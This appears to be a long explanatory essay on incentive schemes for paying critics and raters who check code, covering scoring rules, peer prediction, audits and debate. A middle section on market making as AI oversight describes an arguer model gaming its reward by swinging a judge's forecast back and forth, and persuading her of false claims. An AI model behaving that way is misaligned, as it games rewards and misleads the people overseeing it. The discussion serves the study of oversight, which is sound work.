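A critic's pay under the rule depends on when she revises the forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben each read the program and reach a verdict that is right 80% of the time, and their verdicts are independent given the truth.

If Ana goes first and thinks there is a bug, she moves the forecast from 50% to 80%. She gains 0.678 bits if she is right and loses 1.322 if she is wrong. On average she gains 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.28 bits, or about $28.

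Ben then has a 68% chance of agreeing with her. If he agrees, he raises the forecast to 94% and expects to earn $12. If he disagrees, the two verdicts cancel out, so he returns the forecast to 50% and expects to earn $32. Averaged over both cases, he expects to add 0.18 bits and earn about $18. Ben earns more when he disagrees, but he can't profit by pretending to. If he agreed with Ana but moved the forecast back to 50%, he would expect to lose $56.

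Both critics would therefore like to go first. A third critic of the same ability would earn only about $13, because each verdict adds less than the one before.

The same sums give the cost of a second opinion. If reading the program takes $900 worth of effort, the laboratory must offer at least $3,237 per bit for Ana to read it, and at least $4,933 per bit for Ben to read it after her. At the higher rate, Ana expects to earn $1,372 for the same $900 of effort.

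### Findings that only work together

Suppose one part of the program records when each file was last used, and another reads those records to decide which files to delete. Each part is equally likely to use local time or universal time. The program deletes the wrong files exactly when the two parts use different time standards.

Ana reads the recording code and finds that it uses universal time. A bug is still 50% likely, so she leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing. Ben reads the other part, finds that it uses local time, and moves the forecast from 50% to 100%. He earns $100 for adding one bit of information, so both would prefer to go last.

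Ben can do this only if Ana has written down what she found. If critics post only probabilities, Ana leaves the forecast at 50%, which tells Ben nothing, so he leaves it there too. They agree on 50%, although their combined findings would give them the answer. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) uses a similar example with two coin flips. A buyer should therefore ask critics for their findings as well as their forecasts, though under this rule Ana has no financial reason to write hers down before Ben does.

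Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that, in general, a critic's expected pay under the logarithmic rule equals the amount by which her information reduces uncertainty about the answer, given everything already revealed. At 50%, there is one bit of uncertainty. Ana and Ben's overlapping verdicts together remove 0.46 bits, and the two facts about time settings together remove the whole bit.

### When critics share at once

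The question-and-answer model in the previous section let each person answer only once. In a market, a critic can revise the forecast several times, reveal part of what she knows, or mislead the others and correct the forecast later. Chen and Waggoner (2017) worked out in *Informational Substitutes* when people in such a market reveal their information immediately and when they hold it back.

The value of some evidence A, written V(A), is how well the buyer expects to do if it learns A and then makes the best choice available. Adding evidence B is worth V(A and B) − V(A). Pieces of evidence are substitutes if this difference never rises as the buyer learns more, and complements if it never falls.

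The definition has three versions, which differ in what counts as "learning more". The weak version considers only whole reports, the moderate version also considers parts of reports, and the strong version also considers reports with random noise deliberately added.

The difference matters when a report contains several findings. Suppose Ana and Ben have found the same $6,000 bug, and each also knows one of the two time settings, which are worth $5,000 together and nothing apart. Either report alone is worth $6,000, and the pair is worth $11,000, less than the $12,000 sum, so the whole reports are weak substitutes. But Ana can split hers, and she does best to report the shared bug immediately, before Ben does, and keep her time setting until later.

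Chen and Waggoner's main theorems assume that critics take turns in a known order and that different findings always lead to different forecasts. The theorems don't apply to the exact time-setting example because it violates the second assumption: Ana's forecast stays at 50% whatever she finds.

If the pieces of evidence are strict substitutes in the strong sense, then in every equilibrium each critic truthfully reveals what she knows before the next critic's first turn. If they are strict complements in the strong sense, each critic delays as long as possible, revealing nothing until everyone who leaves the market before her has had a last turn. The result for complements covers only equilibria in which each critic's plan remains her best choice at every turn.

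The converses also hold. If the pieces of evidence are not strong substitutes, information and turns can be assigned so that no equilibrium of that stricter kind has everyone revealing immediately. If the pieces are not strong complements, information and turns can be assigned so that no such equilibrium has everyone delaying.

The proof uses two critics. Suppose Ana has the first and third turns and Ben has the second. By the end, the market reflects all the information the two of them have, so their combined expected pay is fixed, and whatever Ben earns comes out of Ana's share. She reveals whatever leaves Ben with the least to add. With the overlapping verdicts, telling the truth at once cuts his expected pay from $28 to $18. With the time settings, telling the truth at once would raise his pay from nothing to $100, so she keeps quiet.

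These predictions assume that people calculate perfectly. In Jian and Sami's laboratory markets, the predictions held only when people traded in a fixed order.

The same definitions help a buyer decide whom to hire. If the critics' reports are substitutes and the laboratory can afford five critics, it can choose them one at a time, each time picking the critic whose report it expects to add most to those already chosen. This method secures at least 63% of the extra value that the best group of five would bring. With complements, it can fail completely, because a report may look worthless without its counterpart, just as neither half of the time-setting bug looks worth paying for alone. Chen and Waggoner show that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result for complements.

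### Changing the scoring rule or the question

Critics share early when their findings are substitutes, so a buyer might look for a scoring rule that makes them substitutes. Chen and Waggoner prove that findings that are independent given the truth, as the overlapping verdicts were, are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, though they may not be under the quadratic rule.

For example, suppose the laboratory starts out 90% sure that the program is sound, and the two critics are each right 80% of the time. The logarithmic rule pays $100 per bit, and the quadratic rule pays $100 times the improvement in score. The table gives the critics' average pay under each rule.

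| Scoring rule | Goes first | Goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $10.48 | $8.54 |
| Quadratic | $1.52 | $1.90 |

Under the quadratic rule, both critics would rather go second, because the rule pays more for the second warning. The first warning raises the probability of a bug from 10% to 31%, and the second raises it from 31% to 64%. A laboratory that chose this rule to avoid infinite losses could therefore give its critics a reason to wait.

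Chen and Waggoner suggest designing a scoring rule that is most sensitive to changes near the starting forecast and less sensitive further away, which makes early evidence more valuable relative to later evidence. But they also prove that this can't always work. The two time settings, for example, are complements under every scoring rule and for every decision the laboratory might face, and would still be complements if each part of the program used universal time with any probability between 25% and 75%. More generally, two findings about a yes-or-no question are always complements if neither alone can move the forecast by more than some amount and both together always move it by at least twice that amount.

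It is much easier to create complements by accident. Unless the findings sometimes duplicate one another, there is some decision that makes them complements. Suppose the laboratory will halt the program only if it is at least 90% sure of a bug. Ana and Ben's verdicts overlap, so one warning makes the laboratory 80% sure and the program keeps running, while two make it 94% sure and it halts the program. If the laboratory pays critics according to how much they improve this decision, the first warning earns nothing, and each critic will wait for the other to report first. The laboratory can avoid this by paying for improvements in the forecast, even if it still uses the 90% threshold to decide whether to halt.

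These impossibility results apply to a fixed question, and the laboratory may be able to change what it asks. Hanson designed his rule to cover many related questions at once, including conditional ones such as how likely a bug is if the recording code uses universal time. If the laboratory also asks which setting each part of the program uses, Ana earns a full bit for her fact and Ben a full bit for his, whatever order they report in. Neither gains by waiting, and each risks losing the bit if someone else reports the fact first. The laboratory's maximum payment rises from $100 to $200 because there are now two bits of uncertainty to remove.

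To do this, the laboratory has to already know that time settings matter, which is often what it hired critics to discover. It could let critics propose questions, but they would then be tempted to propose easy ones they already knew the answers to.

### Averaging over every order

A buyer can also stop critics from competing over turns by making pay independent of the order. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives each person her average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. With two critics, each gets the average of what she would earn by going first and by going second.

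| | Market rule, goes first | Market rule, goes second | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping verdicts | $28 | $18 | $23 |
| Two time settings | $0 | $100 | $50 |

The laboratory's total cost is the same under both rules, but Ana no longer loses by revealing her half of the bug first. The Shapley value also helps with the findings about the empty list and the deletion rule, where each was worth 1% of the pair. Under the proportional-share rule, both critics waited until Friday. Suppose the laboratory instead divides a fixed reward by Shapley value among everyone who reports before it closes the question. If both report on Monday, each gets half. A critic who waits still gets half if the question stays open, but there is a 1% chance that it closes before she reports. If both planned to report on Friday, either could gain slightly by reporting earlier, because there is a 1%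 chance that her report alone would close the question and earn her the whole reward.

Jain and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the Shapley value or to an equal split, because both pay a late contributor no more than an early one for an equally useful fact. Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value pays nothing to someone whose report adds nothing, whatever order the reports are considered in.

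However, ignoring the order of the reports also means ignoring who copied whom. If two critics report the same $10,000 bug, each gets $5,000, even if one copied the other. A critic who submits the same report under two names would get $6,667, leaving the other critic with $3,333. A market scoring rule pays a copier nothing, because repeating a known fact doesn't move the forecast.

Paying by Shapley value also gives critics who can read earlier reports a reason to agree with them. Suppose three critics, each right 80% of the time, have reported a bug, and a fourth with the same accuracy has concluded that there isn't one. Taking all four verdicts together, she thinks a bug is 94% likely. Her Shapley value is calculated partly from orders that put her before the other three, where an honest verdict of "no bug" would look like a bad mistake. At $100 a bit, she expects to earn $59 more by claiming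 that she found a bug too. Under the market scoring rule, she would do best to lower the forecast from 98% to 94%, which is what the laboratory wants.

Sealing the reports solves this problem. If the fourth critic hasn't seen the other verdicts, she expects to earn the most by reporting her own honestly, provided that the others do the same and the laboratory combines the reports correctly. Sealing also makes copying harder, though critics who are friends can still share a finding.

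The Shapley value requires much more of the buyer than the market rule does. In a market with ten critics, the critics supply the ten forecasts needed. To calculate the Shapley value, the laboratory must know what it would have believed after reading each of the 1,024 possible selections of the ten reports. With twenty critics, the number of selections exceeds a million. The laboratory could save work by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the reports could be read, but a human judge who has read all the reports can't reliably say what she would have thought after reading only the second and the seventh. An AI judge could start afresh with each selection. The critics would then be paid for changing the AI judge's assessment, which may not help the laboratory.

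### Paying for work that others use

Sealed reports prevent critics from building on each other's work. In the TopCoder contest that Boudreau and Lakhani ran, the sealed group attracted more participants and more hours of work, but the open group produced the best program.

The open group's prize rule, which rewarded people whose code the top finishers had used, is a rough way of paying for added value. The buyer doesn't have to estimate each contribution's value, because the best programmers show which earlier work they found useful by using it. The experiment can't show how much sharing credit helped, because Boudreau and Lakhani changed the payment and disclosure rules together.

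The three groups competed for $18,000 in total. According to a summary from the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, scores in the open group rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the top. Scores in the sealed group were more erratic, and its members spent considerable effort on poor approaches. Many people read other participants' submissions without submitting anything themselves.

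Boudreau and Lakhani think the lesson that carries over is a trade-off. Sharing unfinished work helps people reuse it but weakens their incentive to produce it. They warn against concluding that openness generally leads to better work at lower cost. A laboratory's equivalent of reused code would be an earlier report that a later critic cites as the starting point for a serious finding. Paying for citations would reward Ana for publishing her time setting early. But critics could agree to cite each other, so the judge would have to check that each cited report had helped.

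A buyer can also get people to share early by separating their pay from the results. Boudreau and Lakhani cite the Human Genome Project, in which more than a thousand scientists received stable, guaranteed funding and agreed in return to publish gene sequences within 24 hours of finding them. A laboratory could pay critics by the hour on condition that they post their notes every evening. This removes the reason to hold findings back, but it doesn't reward careful reading.

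### Market making with AI models

*AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal by Evan Hubinger, uses payment for changing a forecast as a method of scalable oversight. It applies to AI models in training, so the "pay" is the reward that shapes their behaviour. The only person involved is a judge.

One model, the forecaster, predicts what the judge will eventually think about a question, such as whether the file-clearing program is safe. A second model, the arguer, then gives the judge an argument or a piece of evidence chosen to move her opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The forecaster updates its prediction and the arguer looks for another argument, until the predictions stop changing. Developers discard the arguer and use the forecaster to answer questions. Ideally, its answer is what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that might change her mind.

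Suppose the forecaster predicts that the judge will be 90% confident in the program. The arguer tells her that the list of files to keep is empty and that a rule deletes everything not on the list, and her confidence falls to 10%. The arguer earns a large reward and the forecaster gets a poor score. With more training, the forecaster should learn to predict 10% from the start, leaving the arguer little to gain.

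Hanson's rule pays a critic for moving the forecast towards the truth, while Hubinger's rewards the arguer for moving it in either direction. An arguer that could plan ahead might move the forecast from 50% to 90%, back to 40% and up to 90% again. It would be rewarded for 140 percentage points of movement, although a single honest argument would have produced 40. Under Hanson's rule, a critic who did this would be paid only for the overall change from 50% to 90%.

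Hubinger says his proposal resembles Katja Grace's earlier idea of buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this was unworkable, because a liar who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger would address this by training the arguer to be myopic, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current argument. It should then reveal at once everything that moves the forecast in its chosen direction. He expects myopia to be useful for other safety reasons too, and he would check for it using the forecaster and tools for inspecting the models' internal workings. Human critics are not myopic and can't be inspected in this way, so a buyer who wanted to pay people to change a forecast would do better with Hanson's rule.

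A commenter on the post argues that market making is less efficient than debate. Suppose the judge has to add up 1,024 numbers but can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side can claim totals for the two halves of the list, and the other can challenge whichever total is wrong. They repeat this until they reach an addition that the judge can check, which takes about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claimed total for half the list, so the arguer must take her through about a thousand additions.

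Hubinger replies that the arguer could cite the forecaster's own answers to simpler questions. Once the forecaster reliably adds short lists, the judge can use those answers to check sums of longer lists, and the forecaster learns to add those too. The commenter accepts this for arithmetic but doubts that it works for questions with no obvious simpler version. The forecaster might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by its belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. In a debate, the opponent could point out a circular argument this short.

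The commenter also questions whether the predictions would settle. In the commenter's example, a judge looks at a long row of coins one at a time. She estimates the total number of heads by counting the heads she has seen and assuming that half the remaining coins are heads. Each coin the arguer reveals raises or lowers her estimate by half a head. If the arguer picks coins at random, the forecaster can't predict which way the next one will move the estimate, so the arguer keeps earning rewards however good the forecaster becomes. Hubinger replies that an arguer would choose this strategy only if it considered how its behaviour affects the forecaster, and the kind of myopia he wants rules that out. The commenter doubts that anyone knows how to train a model to be myopic in this sense, and Hubinger agrees that his proposed methods may not work.

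Hubinger's post reports no experiments, though he says running some would be valuable. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) has since applied market making to groups of language models, and presents it as an alternative to debate that could scale to more advanced systems.

A more basic difficulty is that the forecaster learns to predict what the judge will believe, even if it is false. Hubinger's partial answer is that an arguer that has persuaded the judge of a false claim can earn a reward by refuting it in its next argument and moving her back. He would also let the arguer question a copy of itself saved when it made the claim. An arguer that learns to expect this has less reason to lie. But the refutation has to convince the judge, and another commenter points out that an argument could persuade her to stop reading. Hubinger accepts that she might find some false arguments more convincing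 than any true one, even after hearing every possible reply.

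## How can critics be paid when nobody can check the answer?

Hanson's rule scores critics against the truth, but the buyer may never find out whether the file-clearing program is safe. The buyer then has only the raters' reports to go on. The simplest rule in that case is output agreement, which pays two raters whenever their verdicts on the same item match.

Suppose the laboratory has a long queue of programs, 10% of them flawed. A rater who reads a program carefully reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, and two careful raters make their mistakes independently. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of programs. If the buyer pays each of them $10 for a match, each averages $8.20 per program and has to do the reading. If they both say "fine" about every program without opening it, they always match, and each collects $10 per program.

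Honest reading was at least an equilibrium when half the programs were faulty and careful reading always revealed which, but with these numbers it isn't. A careful rater says "fine" about 82% of programs, so a colleague who always says "fine" without reading matches her 82% of the time, the same as if he had read everything. If reading takes any effort, he is better off not reading.

Flaws are rare, which weakens the incentive to report them. Careful raters correctly flag 9% of programs and mistakenly flag another 9%, so a rater who thinks she has found a flaw expects her colleague to flag the same program only half the time. If fewer than 10% of the programs were flawed, she would expect him to say "fine" more often than not, and would do better to say "fine" herself, even after checking carefully.

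### Subtracting empty agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) offers a fix for when raters review many items, which is to pay them for agreeing more often about the same item than about unrelated ones. Raters who always say "fine" agree about two unrelated programs as often as about the same one, while careful raters agree more often about the same program because they are both looking at the same code.

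A rater therefore scores a point if she and her colleague agree about a program they both reviewed. The buyer then compares her verdict on a program that only she reviewed with her colleague's verdict on one that only he reviewed, and deducts a point if they agree.

| What the two raters do | Agree on the same program | Agree on unrelated programs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
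| Both always say "fine" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both flag 10% of programs at random | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| One reads, the other always says "fine" | 82% | 82% | 0 |

The 70.5% is how often two careful raters would agree by chance if each flags 18% of programs (0.18² + 0.82² = 0.7048). If reading a program takes $5 worth of effort, raters must be paid at least $43.40 per point to make reading worthwhile.

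Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if raters differ in ability. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that one other equilibrium pays the same. Two careful raters who reverse all their verdicts agree exactly as often as honest ones. But they would flag 82% of the programs, so the buyer would probably notice.

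The pay is erratic. A careful rater gains $43.40 on about 24% of programs, loses $43.40 on about 13% and gets nothing on the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a point, worth $43.40 here, to every payment so that nobody owes money, but the buyer would then pay an average of $48.40 for $5 of effort. Settling up once every hundred programs would be cheaper, since gains would offset most of the losses. The rule also gets more expensive as flaws get rarer. If 2% of programs are flawed, careful work scores only 0.025 on average, so a point has to be worth $199. Planting errors would help by making flaws more common.

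### Turning a verdict into a forecast

The original peer prediction method needs only one item, but the buyer has to know more. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) described it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* with product reviews and academic refereeing in mind. The buyer uses a rater's verdict to forecast a colleague's verdict, then pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast was, using a proper scoring rule.

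In the example, a rater who finds a flaw should expect her colleague to flag the program with a probability of 50%, and one who finds nothing should expect 11%. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $100, the payments are:

| Her verdict | Colleague says "fine" | Colleague says "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine" (an 11% forecast) | $98.80 | $20.75 |
| "Flawed" (a 50% forecast) | $75 | $75 |

If she has found a flaw, reporting it earns $75 and hiding it earns about $60 on average. If she has found nothing, saying so earns about $90 and inventing a flaw earns $75. She earns the most on average by being honest, as long as she expects her colleague to be honest, and she never has to calculate a probability herself.

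To calculate the payments, the buyer must know how common flaws are and how often raters judge them correctly. The raters must believe the same figures. Suppose the buyer still assumes that 10% of programs are flawed, but the raters know that the rate has fallen to 2%. A rater who finds a flaw now thinks there is only a 22% chance that her colleague will flag it too. She expects to earn $81 for saying "fine" and $75 for reporting the flaw, so she hides it. Miller and colleagues discuss estimating the figures from past reviews, but a laboratory that replaces its models every few months may not have reviews that still apply.

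Raters also earn more if they all say "fine" without reading the programs. Each then collects $98.80 a program, compared with an average of $87.49 when everyone reads and reports honestly. A rater who reports a flaw when all the others say "fine" gets $75. Early peer prediction rules in general had this weakness, according to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

### Asking raters to predict one another

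Under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each rater gives a verdict and predicts what share of the raters will give each verdict. The buyer doesn't need to know how common flaws are, but rewards accurate predictions and, separately, verdicts that turn out to be more common than the raters predicted. A verdict's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

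This favours honesty because people treat their own impression as evidence of what others will see. A rater who finds a flaw predicts that 50% of raters will flag the program. Those who find nothing predict 11%, which lowers the average prediction, so she expects more raters to report a flaw than the group predicts.

Suppose many careful raters review a flawed program. About 90% flag it, but on average they predicted that only 43% would, so on a base-2 log scale each "flawed" verdict scores about 1.1 and each "fine" verdict loses 2.4. If the program is sound, "fine" scores 0.1 and "flawed" loses 0.35. A rater who has seen what looks like a flaw thinks the program is equally likely to be flawed or sound, so she expects to gain about 0.36 by reporting it and to lose about 1.15 by hiding it. If everyone says "fine" and predicts that everyone will, the verdicts score zero.

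The method's main requirement is a large number of raters for each item. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that its guarantees hold only as that number grows without limit. A laboratory with thousands of programs can afford perhaps two or three raters for each. They add that a later version works for small groups but pays the maximum to raters who all give the same answer. The raters must also start from the same beliefs about how common flaws are. The original method might suit one important question put to a hundred critics. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting among its applications.

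### Letting the last forecast stand in for the truth

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies Hanson's rule to critics who revise a shared forecast, but scores them against the last critic's forecast instead of the truth. After each revision, the buyer closes the market with a fixed probability, say 5%. When the market closes, the buyer pays the earlier critics as if the final forecast were the true probability of a bug.

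For example, Ana raised the forecast from 50% to 80% and stood to earn $68 if there was a bug or lose $132 if there was none. If the final forecast is 95%, she gets 0.95 × $68 − 0.05 × $132, or $58. If it is 10%, she owes $112.

The last critic's forecast can be used in place of the true answer because she has seen all the earlier forecasts and has information of her own. If Ana expected later critics to raise the forecast on average, she should already have raised it herself. Her best guess at the final forecast is therefore her own honest belief, provided that later critics assume she reported honestly.

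However, Ana can also influence the final forecast. If only one more critic were going to look at the program, Ana could exaggerate to pull that critic's forecast towards her own, and the scoring pays more for confident agreement than for hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough independent critics follow her to make her influence negligible. The last few critics get a flat fee because too few people follow them for this to work.

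Their formula gives the number of later critics needed to make honesty Ana's best choice. If every critic is right 80% of the time and the forecast starts at 50%, that number is nine. With a 5% chance of closing after each revision, a market attracts 20 critics on average, and each critic has a 63% chance of being followed by at least nine more. A critic can't tell in advance whether she will be paid the flat fee, so she still has some reason to read the code. A laboratory that can afford only five critics can't use this design.

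The proof assumes that critics' findings are independent given the truth, as Ana and Ben's overlapping verdicts were. It doesn't cover findings that only work together, like the two time settings. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) raises a broader objection, that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value. If critics come to expect a final forecast of 99% whatever the code does, the first to move it there from 50% collects $92, and anyone who moves it back can expect to lose money. The same review discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders thought they were betting on the real results, so their success is weak evidence about a market that everyone knows will settle at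 its own final price.

### What people did under these rules

Defenders of peer prediction hoped that raters would settle on honesty by default, because they can't easily communicate and mostly prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with 1,988 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who played 861 games.

Each game used a Halloween story in which a group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's, at the other 70%, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and could then claim to have received either kind. The players couldn't talk, but they stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of one another's earlier claims. Each player's bonus was their average reward per round.

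The first two payment rules compared each player with one other player. The last two compared each player with all three others, which let the researchers make unanimous claims unstable or unprofitable.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that settled on one claim | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
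| Three players, both pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium | none |
| Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Players found the profitable lie without communicating. When unanimous agreement on either claim paid the same, they tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Making unanimity unprofitable stopped it, but players then mostly mixed their claims or drifted, and they didn't settle on honesty in any game.

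In 411 of the 861 games, one person played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of these players told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour.

For critics, the result is discouraging but not decisive. The workers were given their information, so flat pay could not discourage them from gathering it, whereas a critic on flat pay has no financial reason to read the code. Gao and colleagues think that peer prediction may be better suited to cases where honesty takes much more effort than gaming the rule. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* notes that the players saw only the payments and that nobody told them honesty was an equilibrium. A real buyer could tell critics this, change the pairings after every item, and hide earlier verdicts. The experiment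 did not test the rule that subtracts agreement across unrelated items.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, one-third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise these, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group.

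The 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, which Gao and colleagues cite, used a task closer to a rater's job. Online workers did content analysis under various social and financial incentives, one of which came with a description of the truth serum. They generally did better than chance, though their performance depended heavily on how hard the task was. The schemes that improved accuracy combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. It is hard to credit the payment formula with the improvement, because thinking about others' answers may itself make people re-examine the task.

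*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling platform and found that peer prediction could perform about as well. But answering a poll takes little work, and none of these experiments asked people to spend hours on an item.

### Raters who want to steer the model

So far we have assumed that raters care only about money and effort. Some may also care how the AI model behaves, and they can influence it if the developer trains on their verdicts. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

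Suppose five raters say how cautious a model should be, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If the developer uses the average, it gets 5. The rater who wants 8 can raise the average to 8 by answering 23. If the developer uses the median, her exaggeration changes nothing, because the middle answer is still 5.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of training on human preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. One person among k doing this can be enough to produce a substantially misaligned model. The paper also proves that any strategyproof method must do k times worse than the best possible model, so preventing manipulation sacrifices more performance as the group grows.

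Preventing raters from gaining by exaggeration can mean choosing the worse output. Suppose four raters prefer version A by one point each, and a fifth prefers version B by 100 points. B is better in total, but if the developer counts strength of preference, every rater has a reason to claim 100. A majority vote removes that incentive, but it picks A.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on a cautious form of the median. It is only approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best model as the numbers of people and samples grow, provided the data cover enough of the relevant cases. The method limits what raters can gain by exaggerating, but it doesn't pay them to read the outputs. A buyer worried about both problems would also need a payment rule. Economists have begun to treat the subject as a field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat,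 2026), for example, gives mechanism design for feedback its own section.

### Shared shortcuts and shared mistakes

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who their colleagues are, and that a rater who makes no effort does no better than a coin toss. Hiding identities keeps two friends from sharing answers, but it doesn't stop raters from using shortcuts they can find separately.

Suppose two raters each paste every program into the same AI model and submit its verdict, and that the model flags 18% of programs, the same share a careful human would. The raters agree every time about the same program and 70.5% of the time about unrelated ones, so they average 0.295 points a program, over two and a half times what careful reading earns. At $43.40 a point, the buyer pays each rater $12.81 a program for a verdict it could have got from the model for a few cents. Mercor has already caught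 contractors using AI in this way. Raters who all used a worthless shortcut, such as flagging the longer half of the programs, would average 0.5 points.

One proposed defence, described in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018), estimates how reliable workers are and sets their scores to zero when they all appear to be giving the same answer to every task. The buyer needs long batches for this, because careful raters may honestly give the same answer throughout a short one. Three careful raters have a 12% chance of honestly calling five programs in a row "fine", but only about a 0.02% chance with twenty. Raters who share a shortcut that gives varied answers, such as copying an AI model's verdicts, would pass the test however long the batch.

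Honest raters can share mistakes too. Suppose the programs contain a new kind of flaw that looks like sound code to everyone except one expert. Her colleague flags such programs only 10% of the time, versus 18% for programs in general. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule counts each verdict once for agreement on its own program and once in the comparison between unrelated programs, so she gains by flagging a program only when her colleague is more likely than usual to flag it too. If she reports the new flaw, she can expect to lose about $7. Every rule in this section has a version of this problem, because each pays people for what their peers are likely to say. A self-resolving market may handle it best if critics write down their reasons, since a good explanation could persuade the later critics whose forecasts decide the expert's pay.

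### Occasional expert audits

The buyer can instead pay an expert to determine the right answers for a random sample of items and reward raters for being right about those. This works only if raters don't know which items the expert will check, so that they have to work carefully on all of them. Dasgupta and Ghosh mention a worry from the online education company Udacity that students who grade carefully during screening may stop once they qualify. Interviews and entrance tests for AI contractors have the same limitation.

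Paying for the share of correct verdicts would fail in the example, because a careful rater is right 90% of the time and so is one who always says "fine". The buyer has to pay more for catching a flaw than for correctly passing a sound program. Suppose the buyer audits 10% of programs, pays $630 for each flag the audit confirms, deducts $70 for each flag it finds to be false, and pays nothing for "fine". A careful rater then averages $5.04 a program, just enough to cover her effort, while a rater who always says "fine" or flags everything averages nothing.

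The expert's time may cost more than the raters' pay. If an audit costs $200, checking 10% of programs adds $20 per program. Checking 1% adds only $2, but the reward for a confirmed flaw has to rise to $6,300 and the penalty to $700. A rater who reviews 100 programs would also have a 37% chance of never having one audited. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives. Large rewards let the buyer check much less often, so their objection is weaker for a laboratory with a few well-paid critics than for a website with thousands of casual ones.

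Their own rule can also use experts, in a less demanding way. If each item has some chance, however small, of including a trusted rater who reports honestly and does better than a coin toss, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. Even if everyone else always says "fine", a rater might be compared with the trusted one, and only reading the program improves her expected score in that comparison. But the pay has to be high enough for a small chance to matter. With a 10% chance of a trusted colleague who is right 90% of the time, a point must be worth $434, and once everyone reads carefully the buyer pays each rater $50 a program. A buyer that knows which raters it trusts can pay only for comparisons with them, which brings the average payment back to $5.

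The buyer should have experts check some programs that both raters passed, as well as those the raters disagree about. If experts saw only the disagreements, nobody would ever audit two raters who always say "fine". Auditing programs that raters agree on is the only one of these methods that can expose a mistake all the raters share, and it lets the buyer pay the lone expert who spotted the new kind of flaw.

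Audits need someone whose verdict deserves more trust than the raters'. Miller and colleagues object that rating the ratings only shifts the problem of effort and honesty to whoever does the second rating. An auditor paid by the hour could skim too. For the file-clearing program, an auditor could settle only narrow claims, such as what the program deletes when the network fails. The buyer could have a random sample of those claims audited and pay critics according to the results.

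## What happened when people were paid to win debates?

For some questions, the buyer has no auditor it can trust. Debate is an attempt to check answers without one. The buyer hires two experts to argue for opposite answers and asks a judge who knows less than either of them to pick the winner. This gives each expert a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work.

If the buyer pays only the winner, a debate is a winner-take-all contest with two entrants. The winner is whoever the judge believes at the end, whereas a jailbreak prize goes to whoever passes a defined test. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, and their argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

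Suppose Ana has to argue that a laboratory's file-clearing program is safe, and Ben that it isn't. Ana says, truthfully, that the program deletes only files that are missing from a list of files to keep. Ben replies that the list is empty whenever the network is down, and quotes the line of code responsible. The judge can check that line even though she couldn't read the whole program. If Ana could have chosen her side, she would have done better to choose Ben's, which is how debate is supposed to reward honesty.

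Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. An expert paid for convincing the judge is like the physicist whose pay depends on a layperson's approval. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training AI models on human approval. Consultancy is a weak baseline because few real advisers are wrong half the time, so debate could beat it and still do worse than an ordinary adviser who tries to be honest.

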